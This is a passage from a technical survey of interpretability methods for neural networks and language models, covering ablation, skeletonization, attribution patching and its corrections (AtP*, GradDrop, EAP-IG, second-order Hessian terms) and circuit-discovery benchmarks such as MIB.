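Duplicates are less of a problem for pruning, as long as the procedure removes one part at a time and recalculates the scores after each removal. Once skeletonization has removed one of two duplicate units, the other should get a higher score in the next round. Deleting every low-scoring unit at once could remove both.

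### Why researchers still rely on removal

The usual way to test a part's importance is still to remove it and rerun the network. *The Hydra Effect* mentions a proposal to treat ablation as the gold standard of evidence in interpretability, but warns against assuming that a component with a small effect is unimportant. A large effect is better evidence, provided that the replacement value didn't cause it. Self-repair also tends to be incomplete, so if later layers restore 70% of a lost logit, the remaining 30% can still be measured.

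The main argument for removal over derivatives is that removal requires no assumption about how the network behaves between the intact and altered states. Li and Janson object that gradients describe only small changes and can misrepresent a component's importance in a highly nonlinear model, even when averaged over many inputs. Derivatives also share some of removal's problems. Using them to estimate a removal effect still requires assuming a replacement value, which is zero when a unit's activation is multiplied by the slope, for example. A derivative at the intact network can also miss a dormant backup, as a single removal can.

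Controls can reduce some of the weaknesses of removal. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* recommends comparing the chosen head with similar heads, on data not used to choose it. It also recommends a continuous measure that isn't already at its limit, since accuracy, for example, can't fall if the model gets every answer wrong before the ablation.

Comparison with the removal of other parts can greatly change how a result is interpreted. In the grammar tests in *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, mean ablation of the most relevant 1% of units lowered performance by 7.9% on average. Mean ablation of random units lowered it by 5.8%, which makes the 7.9% drop weaker evidence that the selected units are especially important.

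In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) identified circuits of attention heads and MLPs for six tasks in five language models, then set each circuit's components to zero. On most tasks, this lowered accuracy more than zeroing a random set with the same numbers of heads and MLPs. The circuits were therefore necessary for those tasks, and the drop in accuracy wasn't just due to removing that many components.

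Li and Subramani then measured how much performance on each task dropped when they removed *another* task's circuit. The drop was almost as large as when they removed the task's own circuit, with an average difference of 0.7 percentage points for circuits from one search method and 5.4 for those from another. The circuits consisted largely of the same MLPs, which many tasks depend on. Circuits made of individual neurons were much more specific, and removing one reduced performance on its own task far more than on the others. They repeated their experiments with mean ablation and reached the same conclusions.

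## First-order estimates in modern networks: attribution patching

Attribution patching uses gradients to estimate the effects of activation patching. It takes the same derivative as skeletonization but uses a different output score and replacement value. It usually ranks most of the important components near the top, but its estimates of how much they matter can be badly wrong.

### The same derivative as in skeletonization

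Activation patching replaces a component's activation a with a′, its value on a contrasting input, and measures the change in an output score L. Attribution patching assumes that L changes along a straight line, with the slope it has at a:

L(a′) − L(a) ≈ (a′ − a) · ∂L/∂a

In a language model, an activation is usually a list of numbers, each with its own slope. If an activation changes from (0.9, 0.2) to (0.4, 0.5) and the slopes are 2 and −1, the estimate is 2 × (−0.5) + (−1) × 0.3 = −1.3.

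*Attribution Patching*, Nanda's write-up of work begun at Anthropic, presented the method. It takes one forward pass on each of the two inputs to record the activations, and one backward pass to compute the slopes. Subtraction and multiplication then give the estimate for every component. Nanda calculated the time saved for GPT-2 XL, which has 1,200 attention heads. Patching each head at each position of a 100-token prompt takes 120,000 forward passes. A backward pass takes about as long as two forward passes, so attribution patching takes about as long as four forward passes, making it about 30,000 times faster.

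Now let the replacement be zero and the score be the error E. The estimate becomes

(0 − a) · ∂E/∂a = −a · ∂E/∂a

Skeletonization estimates a unit's relevance as −∂E/∂α, where the gate α multiplies the unit's activation a. Since ∂E/∂α = a · ∂E/∂a, this is identical to attribution patching's estimate of the effect of setting the activation to zero.

The gate also works for other replacement values, if closing it blends in the replacement instead of fading to zero:

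activation = αa + (1 − α)a′

With the gate fully open, minus the derivative of L with respect to α is exactly the attribution patching formula. The true effect is again the area under a curve of slopes between gate 0 and gate 1, and the estimate is its height at gate 1. The estimate can therefore be misleading for all the same reasons as in 1988.

Nanda also proposed attention attribution, a version that uses no contrasting prompt. It multiplies each attention weight by its gradient, which Nanda described as a linear approximation to zero ablation. Apart from the sign and the choice of score, this product is the estimated relevance of the attention weight.

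### From a training set to a pair of prompts

Mozer and Smolensky needed a special error function because the slope of the squared error approaches zero as a network becomes well trained. Attribution patching has the same problem with one popular score, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the altered model's predictions are from the intact model's. The divergence is zero for the intact model and can't be negative, so its slope there is zero for every component. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (Syed, Rager and Conmy, 2023) therefore avoids it. A common choice is the logit of the right answer minus the logit of a wrong one, which Nanda recommends partly because it is close to a linear function of the final residual stream.

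With a contrasting input, attribution patching estimates which components carry the difference between two prompts, so it can miss components that the model needs for both. On IOI, the name-completion task, the two prompts can be identical except for which name appears a second time. On both, the model has to recognise English and predict that a name comes next. A component that only does this kind of work has nearly the same activation on both prompts, so a′ − a is close to zero and so is its estimate, however steep the slope. With a replacement value of zero, the same component could get a high score.

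Researchers apply attribution patching to single prompts, whereas Mozer and Smolensky added up the slopes over a training set. Using a single prompt removes one cause of vanishing slopes, because training pushes the sum towards zero but not each slope. When researchers use many prompts, they usually take the absolute value of each estimate before averaging, as Syed and colleagues did. A component with estimates of +2 on one prompt and −2 on another then scores 2 instead of 0, but the score no longer shows whether the component helps or harms.

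Finally, modern networks have many more parts to score. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, count each neuron at each token position separately, which gives 2.7 billion parts for a 1,024-token prompt in the 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla. Researchers also score *edges*, the connections through which one component's output reaches another component's input. For an edge, the formula multiplies the change in the sender's output by the gradient at the receiver's input. The number of edges grows roughly with the square of the number of components, so patching each edge separately soon takes too long, even in small models.

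### Taylor scores, connection gates and head masks

The formula had already come back into use for pruning. In *Pruning Convolutional Neural Networks for Resource Efficient Inference*, Molchanov, Tyree and colleagues (2016) used it to choose which filters to remove from image classifiers. They began with the Taylor expansion behind Optimal Brain Damage (OBD) but kept the first-order term and dropped the second-order (curvature) term. Their score for a filter is the size of its activation times the gradient, averaged over the filter's output on an image and then over images.

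OBD dropped the slope because it averages to zero after training. Molchanov and colleagues instead averaged the absolute values of the product, which reflect how much it varies from image to image. The squares in their 2019 scores reflect this variation similarly.

To test the score, they removed each filter separately, measured the absolute change in error, and compared the rankings. The table gives the average rank correlation within layers for two image classifiers, AlexNet and VGG-16, on several tasks:

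| Network and task | Weight size | OBD | Taylor score |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, flower species | 0.17 | 0.64 | 0.77 |
| AlexNet, bird species | 0.36 | 0.54 | 0.81 |
| VGG-16, flower species | 0.19 | 0.21 | 0.60 |
| VGG-16, bird species | 0.27 | 0.59 | 0.73 |
| AlexNet, ImageNet | 0.57 | 0.58 | 0.58 |

The first-order score did at least as well as OBD each time, and in Molchanov and colleagues' implementation it was 30 times faster to compute. On ImageNet, the only task in the table for which they hadn't adapted an already trained network, it did hardly better than the size of the weights. The scores were also not comparable between layers. When the researchers ranked all filters together, the correlations fell to between 0.02 and 0.37. Rescaling the scores within each layer raised the correlations to between 0.55 and 0.78.

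The same experiments gave a reason for ignoring the sign of the change in error. When Molchanov and colleagues removed many filters in a fixed order, without retraining, the network stayed more accurate if they started with the filters whose removal changed the error least in either direction than if they started with those whose removal reduced it. Removals that each helped a little on their own apparently did damage in combination.

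Lee, Ajanthan and Torr (2018), in *SNIP*, put a gate on every connection and computed the derivatives before training, typically from a single batch of about 100 images. They kept the connections whose derivatives were largest in magnitude and trained only those. The derivatives have not yet vanished this early, though Lee and colleagues warned that initial weights must not be so large that they saturate the units.

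They also argued that their score differs from Mozer and Smolensky's, which is meant to find the parts whose removal does the least harm. Their score ignores the sign of the derivative, which makes sense in an untrained network because a connection that increases the error now may learn to reduce it. But apart from the absolute value and a rescaling, the derivative is the same one Mozer and Smolensky would have got from the connection gates they had suggested.

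In *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?* (2019), Michel, Levy and Neubig gave each attention head in a transformer a mask variable, which is a gate that leaves the head unchanged at 1 and removes it at 0. They scored each head's importance by the average absolute derivative of the loss with respect to its mask, then pruned the heads with the lowest scores. *Interpreting and Exploiting Functional Specialization in Multi-Head Attention under Multi-task Learning* (2023) uses this score to remove the most important heads for each task and see whether different tasks rely on different heads.

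*Rethinking the Role of Scale for In-Context Learning* (2022) computes the same score by multiplying activation by gradient, and applies it to a language model with 66 billion parameters. *Importance Scoring of Transformer Attention Heads in Learning Tabular Data* (2026) recalculates the score after every pass through the training data to track how heads become important as a model learns.

### Descent and rediscovery

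The reference lists show that some of these researchers built on the work of 1988 to 1990 and that others probably arrived at the same formula independently. Lee and colleagues cite skeletonization, OBD and Karnin's method. *Pruning for Feature-Preserving Circuits in CNNs* (Hamblin, Konkle and Alvarez, 2022) credits Mozer and Smolensky with introducing the SNIP score itself, despite the differences that Lee and colleagues had pointed out.

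Hamblin and colleagues then applied the pruning score, which traces back to skeletonization, to interpretability. They replaced the error with the activation of one chosen filter in an image classifier, and scored the kernels (the small blocks of weights connecting one filter to another) by how much they affected it. They kept only the highest-scoring kernels and did not retrain, because they wanted to find a circuit the network already contained. One filter in AlexNet had 12,864 kernels leading to it, and a circuit of 13 closely reproduced its activations. Across several networks, selecting kernels by gradient-based scores preserved the chosen filters better than selecting them by weight size.

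The line of descent to attribution patching is less direct. In 2016, Molchanov and colleagues cited OBD and Optimal Brain Surgeon, but not skeletonization. They noted that Figurnov and colleagues had independently devised a similar score for positions within an image. Several of them also wrote the 2019 comparison that credited Mozer with the gate, so they probably rediscovered the score in 2016 and found the precedent later.

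Kramár and colleagues trace the attribution patching formula to Figurnov, Molchanov and Nanda, and mention Michel's head scores as a similar method. They cite neither skeletonization nor OBD. The chain of citations reaches OBD through Molchanov and colleagues' 2016 paper, but OBD discarded the first-order term that attribution patching uses. Skeletonization, the older method that does use this term, is missing from the chain.

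### A weak correlation and a good circuit

Syed and colleagues searched for circuits with edge attribution patching, which estimates the effect of patching every edge and keeps the edges with the largest absolute estimates. They compared it with ACDC, an earlier method that patches edges one at a time and removes those with little effect. They treated the circuits that other researchers had worked out by hand as the correct answers for three tasks: IOI, greater-than, and completing the documentation of a Python function (the docstring task).

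Edge attribution patching did best on two of the tasks and on average over all three, while ACDC did better on the third. This is surprising because edge attribution patching, the faster method, only approximates the effects that ACDC measures, and the approximation was poor. On the docstring task, the estimates explained only 27% of the variation in the measured effects (R² = 0.27), and the line of best fit had a slope of 0.531.

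A small example shows how such an estimate can still find the right edges. Suppose there are ten edges, and only three have any effect:

| | Edge 1 | Edge 2 | Edge 3 | Edges 4 to 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measured effect | 1 | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| Estimate | 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The estimates put the three edges in the wrong order and are off by a factor of three for two of the effects. R² is only 0.28, yet keeping the three edges with the highest estimates recovers the right circuit. Syed and colleagues' results on IOI showed a somewhat similar pattern. The estimates for edges in the circuit were more spread out, and only six edges outside the circuit had estimates above 0.25 in absolute value.

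The benchmark also scored methods on their agreement with the handmade circuits rather than with patching, and those circuits can include components that patching misses. Nanda gives backup heads as an example. When the main heads fail, the backups' adjustments can cancel out over the full change from one activation to the other, so patching shows little effect. The slope at the starting point may still be far from zero, in which case attribution patching flags the head. An error in estimating the patching effect can therefore help find the circuit. Syed and colleagues acknowledge that handmade circuits are imperfect, which limits what agreement with them can prove.

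The slope of 0.531 mostly reflects scatter, so it doesn't quite support their conclusion that attribution patching makes effects look about twice as large as they are. The slope of an ordinary line of best fit is the correlation times the ratio of the two spreads. An R² of 0.27 corresponds to a correlation of 0.52, so a slope of 0.531 means that the estimates and the measured effects were about equally spread out. Halving every estimate to correct for the low slope would not improve the ranking.

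The largest estimates were too large, however. When Syed and colleagues gradually moved the activation for each of these edges towards its replacement value, the score changed quickly at first and then levelled off, so extrapolating from the initial slope overestimated the total change. They also found that running ACDC, which measures each edge's effect exactly, on the edges kept by the fast method gave better results on the docstring task than the fast method alone.

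### Large activations and normalisation

The estimate assumes a small change, so Nanda expected it to work best for small parts of the network. On the IOI task in GPT-2 Small, it closely matched activation patching for the outputs of attention heads and of most layers. It did badly for the first MLP, which seems to extend the model's token embeddings, and for the residual stream as a whole.

Attribution patching failed on the residual stream even in the last layers, where Nanda had expected near-perfect results because so little of the network remains. The final normalisation caused this failure. Suppose again that a logit is the first entry of the stream divided by the stream's length. If the stream is (5, 0), the logit is 1. Replacing the stream with (3, 4), which has the same length, lowers the logit to 0.6. But the logit's slope at (5, 0) is zero with respect to both entries. Changing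 the first entry changes the length in proportion, so the logit stays at 1, and a tiny change to the second entry barely affects the length. The estimated change is therefore 0 instead of −0.4.

As a remedy, Nanda suggests treating the scale as a constant when computing the gradient. In the example, the slope for the first entry is then 1/5, and the estimate is −2/5 = −0.4, which is exact because the two streams have the same length. The remedy would be less accurate for streams of different lengths, and it would hide any case where the model uses the rescaling to compute something.

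### Saturated attention

Kramár and colleagues looked for important components that attribution patching misses. They planned to use attribution patching as a filter, then measure the components with the highest estimates by activation patching. This measurement would correct a high estimate for an unimportant component, but an important component with a low estimate may never be measured. They tested Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters and found two causes of such misses.

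One was saturation, mostly in the queries and keys of attention heads. A head compares a query, computed at the current position, with a key at each available position. The softmax function turns the match scores into attention weights that add up to 1 and determine how much information the head takes from each position. If only one key changes, softmax reduces to the logistic function, the squashing function of the 1980s.

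Suppose a key's match score is 5 points above the score that gives an attention weight of one half. Its attention weight is then 0.993, and the slope of that weight with respect to the score is only 0.0066. If the replacement key lowers the match score by 6, the weight falls to 0.269.

| | Change in attention weight |
|---|---|
| Slope times change in match score | −0.04 |
| Actual change | −0.72 |

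Attribution patching estimates about a twentieth of the actual change. The error depends on where the gradient is taken. If it is taken at the contrasting prompt, where the weight is 0.269, the slope is 0.197 and the estimated change is +1.18, which is too large. Nanda considers overestimates like this more acceptable than underestimates.

Kramár and colleagues correct the error by computing this step exactly. They insert the replacement query or key, recalculate the attention weights, and multiply the change in the weights by the gradient with respect to those weights. In the example, the calculation uses −0.72 instead of −0.04. The straight-line approximation now applies only to the rest of the network. Applying the correction to all queries and keys takes less computation in total than two forward passes. On a prompt about countries and cities in the 12-billion-parameter model, the correction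 accounted for most of the improvement in the ranking of attention components.

For neurons, they avoided a similar problem by patching each neuron's output rather than the total input to its activation function. Activation patching gives the same result either way, but patching the output means the estimate doesn't have to approximate that function.

### Effects that cancel

The other cause was cancellation. A component can raise the score directly while lowering it through later layers, and if the two effects are nearly equal, a small error in either can bring the estimate close to zero. Suppose the direct effect is +1.00 and the indirect effect is −0.90, so that patching would give +0.10. If the gradient gives the direct effect correctly but overstates the indirect effect by 10%, as −0.99, the estimate is only +0.01.

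Kramár and colleagues' remedy, GradDrop, repeats the backward pass once for each layer, blocking the gradient through that layer's output. Each pass estimates the effect of the patch with that layer held at its normal output. They average the absolute values of these estimates, with a small correction because blocking a component's own layer always gives an estimate of zero.

Suppose the model in the example has 11 layers and the whole indirect effect passes through one of them. Blocking that layer gives an estimate of 1.00, blocking the component's own layer gives 0, and blocking each of the other nine gives 0.01. The corrected average is 1.09 / 10, or about 0.11. This is close to the true 0.10 only by coincidence, since GradDrop isn't designed to recover the exact effect, only to keep a component from vanishing from the ranking when two of its effects cancel.

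In the 12-billion-parameter model, GradDrop greatly improved the ranks of three important neurons that plain attribution patching had placed far too low. Two of them had direct effects 5.35 and 12.2 times as large as their total effects, as cancellation would produce. The third had no direct effect, so any cancellation must have occurred between indirect paths. Because GradDrop stops one layer at a time from responding, it may also reveal some components whose removal a later layer would otherwise compensate for.

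GradDrop needs as many backward passes as the model has layers, or about half as many if the computation reuses intermediate results. GradDrop helped less when Kramár and colleagues averaged over many prompts, because effects that cancel on one prompt often don't cancel on another. For a single pair of prompts, they recommend using GradDrop together with the query and key repair, a combination they call AtP\*. For averages over many prompts, they recommend only the query and key repair for attention and plain attribution patching for neurons.

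### Searching for missed components

Kramár and colleagues compared methods by counting the forward passes each needed to find and measure the components with the largest effects. Attribution patching beat all the alternatives, including patching components in random order, in blocks and in random subsets, and AtP\* improved on it further. The method lost only a little of its advantage when the contrasting prompt was an unrelated piece of text.

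These results concern ranks. Kramár and colleagues did not report how close the estimates were to the measured effects, because their procedure uses patching to get the final numbers. They also warn that patching a whole layer may be too large a change for the method to estimate, and suggest using ordinary patching for layers instead.

They then asked how large an effect AtP\* might still have missed. Patching every remaining component individually would require the computation that AtP\* is meant to save, so they patched random subsets together. For each component, they compared the average effect of the subsets that contained it with the average effect of those that didn't. If effects roughly add up, the difference estimates the component's own effect, and every run provides information about every component.

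A statistical test turns these differences into an upper limit on the effect of any missed component. For example, it may show with 99% confidence that no component outside the top 1,024 has an effect above a certain size. The limit gets tighter with more samples. In one test with a large missed component, the limit settled near that component's true effect reasonably early.

The procedure depends on the effects of components being additive, which they often aren't when one component can compensate for another. Under a simple model of interactions, the resulting bias is proportional to the share of components in each subset, so small subsets reduce it. But the limit applies only to effects that activation patching would show. A component that matters only after another has failed could have a patching effect near zero, in which case missing it would not be an error in the test.

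### Accuracy in newer tests

In 2026, Zhang and Wang measured the errors on 14 combinations of model and task. For the five components with the largest measured effects, they expressed the average error of the estimates as a percentage of the range of measured effects.

| Task | Models tested | Error of attribution patching |
|---|---|---|
| IOI | 5 | 15% to 22% |
| Greater-than | 4 | 7% to 44% |
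| Recalling facts | 5 | 42% to 69% |

The errors are largest for factual recall in every model tested on all three tasks. Zhang and Wang's changes to the prompts don't fully explain this, since they replaced a token with a random one in both the greater-than and factual recall tasks. The error on factual recall also remained high in larger models, at 53% for a model with eight billion parameters and 61% for one with nine billion, compared with 42% for one with 1.5 billion.

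The estimates often ranked components more accurately than they predicted the sizes of the effects. Zhang and Wang measured agreement between the rankings with Kendall's τ, which ranged from 0.35 to 0.72, meaning that about 68% to 86% of pairs of components were in the right order. The highest value came from factual recall in Gemma-2-2B, where the error in the sizes was 52%. An estimate can therefore rank components usefully even when it is a poor guide to how much each one matters.

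Attribution patching can rank attention heads well overall and still miss an important one. On the IOI task in GPT-2 Small, it found 95% of the 20 heads with the largest effects. But one head that detects repeated names ranked 7th by measured effect and 27th by the estimate, which was too small by a factor of 4.4. Patching only the top 20 candidates would have missed it. On the greater-than task in the same model, attribution patching found on average 70% of the five most important heads.

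Zhang and Wang also cite problems that other researchers found. Edin and colleagues showed that softmax biases gradient-based estimates in another way, because lowering the attention to one token raises the attention to others. Méloux and colleagues found that results can be unstable when the prompts or the method's settings change.

Zhang and Wang traced most of the error to the part of the network after the patched component. For neurons patched before their squashing function, they compared the curvature of that function with the curvature of the final score, which also depends on all the later layers. The two curvatures differed by factors of 2 to 66 and had a correlation of only 0.04. Correcting the estimates with the squashing function's curvature produced errors above 750%, far worse than no correction.

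They conclude that repairs like those in AtP\* are incomplete because they only address the curvature next to the component. This criticism is fair for errors that arise later in the network, which the query and key repair doesn't correct. But their curvature comparison doesn't show that this repair fails to correct the errors it is meant to correct, since the repair recalculates the attention weights exactly and doesn't use local curvature. They left AtP\* out of their accuracy tests because it scores smaller parts of the network than the ones they scored.

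## Reducing the error: path sums, curvature and sampled exact measurements

The slope at a single point can miss most of the effect of removing a part. Researchers have tried to fix this by averaging slopes along a path, adding the curvature, and measuring a few effects exactly to correct the other estimates. Averaged slopes have been most useful for finding circuits. Adding curvature often brings an estimate much closer to the measured effect, but correcting one component this way takes longer than patching it. A small sample of exact measurements can improve thousands of other estimates if their errors are similar.

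### Adding up slopes during training

Karnin's pruning score of 1990, one of those that did poorly in Thimm and Fiesler's comparison, is a path sum. It uses the slopes that backpropagation computes while training moves a weight from a small random value, w_start, to its final value, w_end. Urolagin, Prema and colleagues (2012), in *Multilayer Feed-Forward Artificial Neural Network Integrated with Sensitivity Based Connection Pruning Method*, give the estimated effect of deleting the weight as

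S = −[w_end / (w_end − w_start)] · Σₙ gₙ Δwₙ

where gₙ is the slope and Δwₙ the change in the weight at step n. Training computes all of these quantities anyway, so the only extra work is adding them up.

Suppose training with the error (w − 2)² again starts at w = 0.5 and ends at w = 2. If the steps are small, the products add up to the fall in error, from 2.25 to 0. The factor in front is 2 / 1.5, so the estimate is 3. Deleting the weight actually raises the error by 4, while the slope at the end of training would give an estimate of 0.

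The factor is needed because deletion sets the weight to zero, whereas training started from a nonzero value. Using it means assuming that the average slope over the distance the weight travelled in training also holds between zero and the final weight. This assumption can fail badly when a weight moves towards zero. If the error is (w − 0.4)² and training takes the weight from 0.5 to 0.4, the error falls by 0.01 and the factor is −4. The estimate is then −0.04, which implies that deleting the weight would lower the error, but deletion would actually raise it by 0.16.

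The other weak point is that all the weights move at once. Suppose the error is (w₁ + w₂ − 2)² and both weights rise together from almost 0 to 1. The error falls from about 4 to 0 and each weight gets a score of about 2, although deleting either one raises the error by only 1. If the training steps are small, the sums for all the weights, before rescaling, add up to the total fall in error during training. They divide that fall among the weights, which is not the same as measuring the effect of removing each one.

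Urolagin and colleagues used the scores to prune a digit-recognition network with 35 hidden units, deleting every connection below a threshold after each 1,000 epochs. After the first 82 deletions, its accuracy on the training digits was 96.8%. But at 4,000 epochs, with the highest of their three thresholds, deleting 61 connections reduced it to 51.9%. Another 1,000 epochs of training brought it back to 97.0%. Some low scores must have been badly wrong, at least for connections deleted together, but the accuracy after retraining doesn't reveal this error.

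### Averaging slopes between two inputs

Integrated gradients, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan introduced in 2017, uses a straight line instead of the path that training happened to take. For an input value z and a baseline value z′, the attribution is

(z − z′) · (1/m) Σₖ ∂M/∂z, taken at z′ + (k/m)(z − z′)

where M is the output score and k runs from 1 to m. If z is the only thing that changes along the line, the result approaches the exact effect of the replacement as m grows, because it approximates the area under the curve of slopes.

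This handles saturation well. In the earlier attention head example, replacing a key lowered its match score from 5 to −1 and its attention weight by 0.72, but the slope at the start predicted a fall of only 0.04. The average of five slopes, taken at scores of 5, 3.8, 2.6, 1.4 and 0.2, predicts a fall of 0.60.

Usually, though, all the inputs move along the line together. The attributions then divide the total change in the output among the inputs, much as Karnin's sums divide the fall in error among the weights.

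Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, applied the idea to the edges of a language model. Their method, EAP-IG, blends the token embeddings of the two prompts in several proportions, runs the model on each blend, and averages the gradients. The score for an edge from component u to component v is

(z′ᵤ − zᵤ) · (average of ∂L/∂zᵥ over the blends)

where zᵤ and z′ᵤ are the sender's outputs on the two prompts, L is the loss, and the gradient is taken at the receiver's input. Five blends were enough, and all 32,491 edges of GPT-2 Small share the same five backward passes. The blends also make it possible to use the Kullback–Leibler divergence as the score, because its slope is zero only at the intact model.

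The whole prompt changes along EAP-IG's path, while patching an edge changes only that edge. Using more blends would therefore give a better average, but not the exact effect of patching. Hanna and colleagues found that EAP-IG's estimates did not consistently have smaller errors than those of plain edge attribution patching (EAP). EAP-IG also agreed less well than EAP with exact patching's ranking of all edges. It did better on the measures that matter for finding a circuit. Its scores correlated more strongly with the measured effects (above 0.8 on each of six tasks), and it identified more of the 50 or so most important edges.

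They judged the circuits by faithfulness, which is how much of the model's performance remains after patching every edge outside the circuit. On subject–verb agreement, plain EAP's circuits were completely unfaithful until it could keep 1,000 edges. It gave too low a score to the edge from the token embeddings to the first MLP, and little else works without that edge. Its circuits of 100 and 200 edges disappeared once the researchers discarded components with no connection to the input or output. EAP-IG kept the crucial edge. On IOI, however, both methods levelled off at a faithfulness of about 0.6 when they used the difference in logits, while circuits from exact patching soon exceeded 0.8.

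### The circuit benchmark

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, short for Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, compared such methods on four tasks and four language models. For each method they built circuits of different sizes, from 0.1% of the model's edges upwards, and measured

faithfulness = (circuit's score − empty circuit's score) / (full model's score − empty circuit's score)

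The score is the logit of the right answer minus that of the answer to the contrasting prompt. A faithfulness of 1 means that the circuit has the same score as the full model. Two metrics summarise faithfulness across circuit sizes. CPR is the area under the curve of faithfulness against circuit size, so higher is better. CMD is the area between that curve and 1, so lower is better.

EAP-IG did best on average by both measures, but its lead over plain EAP is much clearer in CPR than in CMD. Over the 11 combinations of model and task, its CMD averages 0.068, against 0.075 for EAP and 0.72 for random scores. Without IOI in Qwen-2.5, EAP would be slightly ahead on CMD. In the tables of Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025), *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, EAP-IG has a higher CPR than EAP in all 11 combinations, with an average of 1.56 against 0.93.

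Exact patching of every edge was too slow for the two larger models, Gemma-2 and Llama-3.1, and it did not always give the best results where Mueller and colleagues could run it. It had the best CMD for IOI in GPT-2 (0.02), but a poor one in Qwen-2.5 (0.49, against 0.02 for EAP-IG). On a model trained to contain a known circuit, it did worse than random scores. They used fewer examples for exact patching because it is slow, which may partly explain the poor results. But exact patching also measures edges one at a time, while the benchmark removes thousands together, and reducing the error of each estimate doesn't correct for that difference.

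Entries to the 2025 shared task improved on EAP-IG partly by combining its scores with those of other methods. Averaging the scores of four methods raised the CPR for IOI in GPT-2 from 1.85 to 2.43. Another team recalculated the scores on resampled training data and discarded edges whose scores kept changing sign. The CMD usually stayed the same or improved slightly, but it worsened from 0.14 to 0.45 on multiple-choice questions in Llama-3.1.

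Arora, Acharya and colleagues introduced MAttr in *Matryoshka attribution* (2026). In September 2026, it took first place on the benchmark's leaderboard with an average CPR of 5.6, against 1.95 for the runner-up. MAttr trains a gate on every component. Each gate blends the component's normal activation with its activation on the contrasting prompt, and the gates are trained to preserve the model's answer at every circuit size. Arora and colleagues proved that the first gradient in this training is the attribution patching formula, apart from a constant shift, and that one training step gives integrated gradients on average. Further training can account for interactions between components, which a fixed formula can't.

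MAttr's lead in CPR is less impressive than it looks. A CPR of 5.6 means that the circuits favour the right answer, on average, more than five times as strongly as the full model does, presumably because they leave out components that oppose it. *Slaying the Hydra* (2026) finds that most of the lead comes from overshooting the full model like this. Arora and colleagues also criticise CPR for having no upper limit and for giving most weight to large circuits. A random ranking gets about 0.25 just because the largest circuit is the full model. They therefore added an accuracy measure, which can't exceed 1, and report strong results on it too.

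EAP-IG remains a common choice. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a toolkit for finding circuits, recommends it as the default over a variant that takes about twice as long. *Beyond Patching* (2026) notes that EAP-IG still needs a contrasting prompt aligned with the original, which can be hard to write.

### Adding half the curvature

In June 2026, Zhang and Wang proposed a second-order correction to attribution patching. If patching changes a component's activation by δ, their estimate of the change in the output score is

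∇M · δ + ½ δᵀHδ

where ∇M is the gradient of the score with respect to the activation and H is the Hessian. The first term is attribution patching, and the second is half the curvature in the direction of the patch.

Computing the curvature doesn't require the whole Hessian. A program can compute the gradient, take its dot product with δ, and differentiate the result to get Hδ. The dot product of Hδ with δ is the curvature. Pearlmutter published this technique, the Hessian-vector product, in 1994, a few years after Optimal Brain Damage (OBD). The correction takes about three times as long as a single backward pass.

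With δ = −w, the second term is OBD's saliency, ½hw². Le Cun and colleagues could drop the slope because training had brought the error to a minimum. The slope stays here because training doesn't minimise the logit or log-probability on one particular prompt, and the slope is usually the larger part of the estimate. The curvature can also be negative, which it can't be at a minimum. Unlike OBD, which ignored interactions between weights, δᵀHδ includes the interactions between all the entries of one component's activation, though not those between components.

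The curvature has to be calculated for the whole network after the component, because the curvature of the component's own squashing function is almost unrelated to that of the network.

They also turned the correction into a warning sign. The reliability score is the size of the curvature term divided by the size of the slope term:

R = |δᵀHδ| / (2 |∇M · δ|)

A value far below 1 suggests that the slope alone is accurate, and a value near 1 means that the error may be as large as the estimate. In Pythia-410M, a threshold of 0.3 flagged 40% of components. These included 89% of the components whose estimates were off by more than half, but only 36% of the flagged components had errors that large. In GPT-2 Small, the head that attribution patching had ranked 27th instead of 7th scored 1.32, and the correction moved it up to 12th.

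### When one step overshoots

The attention example shows why curvature at a single point may not be enough. The table gives the estimated change in attention weight when the match score falls from 5 to −1 and when it rises from −1 to 5.

| Estimate | From 5 to −1 | From −1 to 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Slope at the start | −0.04 | +1.18 |
| Slope and curvature at the start | −0.16 | +2.82 |
| Average of five slopes | −0.60 | +0.83 |
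| Five steps, each with slope and curvature | −0.74 | +0.75 |
| Actual change | −0.72 | +0.72 |

For an estimate made from 5, including the curvature helps a little, but the curve is too flat there to predict its shape further on. At −1, the curve is still getting steeper, so including the curvature makes an estimate that was already too large much worse.

Zhang and Wang's remedy is to divide the patch into K equal steps and compute a new slope and curvature at each. If the curvature changes smoothly, the limit on the remaining error shrinks with the square of K, so doubling the number of steps cuts it to a quarter. These are some of their results for attention heads, given as the average error for the five most important components, as a percentage of the range of measured effects:

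| Model and task | Attribution patching | One step | Five steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, greater-than | 7.4% | 0.6% | – |
| GPT-2 Small, IOI | 18.1% | 12.0% | 3.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, IOI | 19.8% | 8.4% | 3.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, greater-than | 19.5% | 7.8% | 6.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, factual recall | 53.2% | 50.5% | 48.7% |
| Pythia-410M, IOI | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% |

The best result on an eight-billion-parameter model was on IOI, where five steps cut the error from 19.8% to 3.5%, a reduction of 82%. A single step reduced it by 57%. On Pythia-410M, a single step overshot and more than doubled the error, but in the other 13 of the 14 combinations it reduced the error by 4% to 92%. Zhang and Wang write that the reduction for attention heads is 72% to 90%. Only one of these combinations reaches that range, so the range may refer to a different measure.

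Factual recall hardly improved in any of the larger models, and curvature may not be the main reason. Zhang and Wang also applied integrated gradients to each head separately, and these estimates should approach the exact effect as the number of steps grows. With 10 steps, the error on factual recall was still 64% in Pythia-410M and 41% in Gemma-2-2B. On IOI in Pythia-410M, going from 10 steps to 35 didn't reduce the error. Unless the output changes very abruptly between the sampled points, this suggests that the estimates and the measurements aren't for quite the same intervention.

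A more basic objection is that correcting the estimate for a component requires at least one backward pass for that component alone, while patching the component requires one forward pass, which is faster and gives the exact effect. Zhang and Wang report that the one-step correction took 2.4 to 28.7 GPU-hours per task on the larger models, compared with about 25 GPU-days for integrated gradients on each head. Patching every head should have taken less time than either, and they had to do it anyway to measure the errors.

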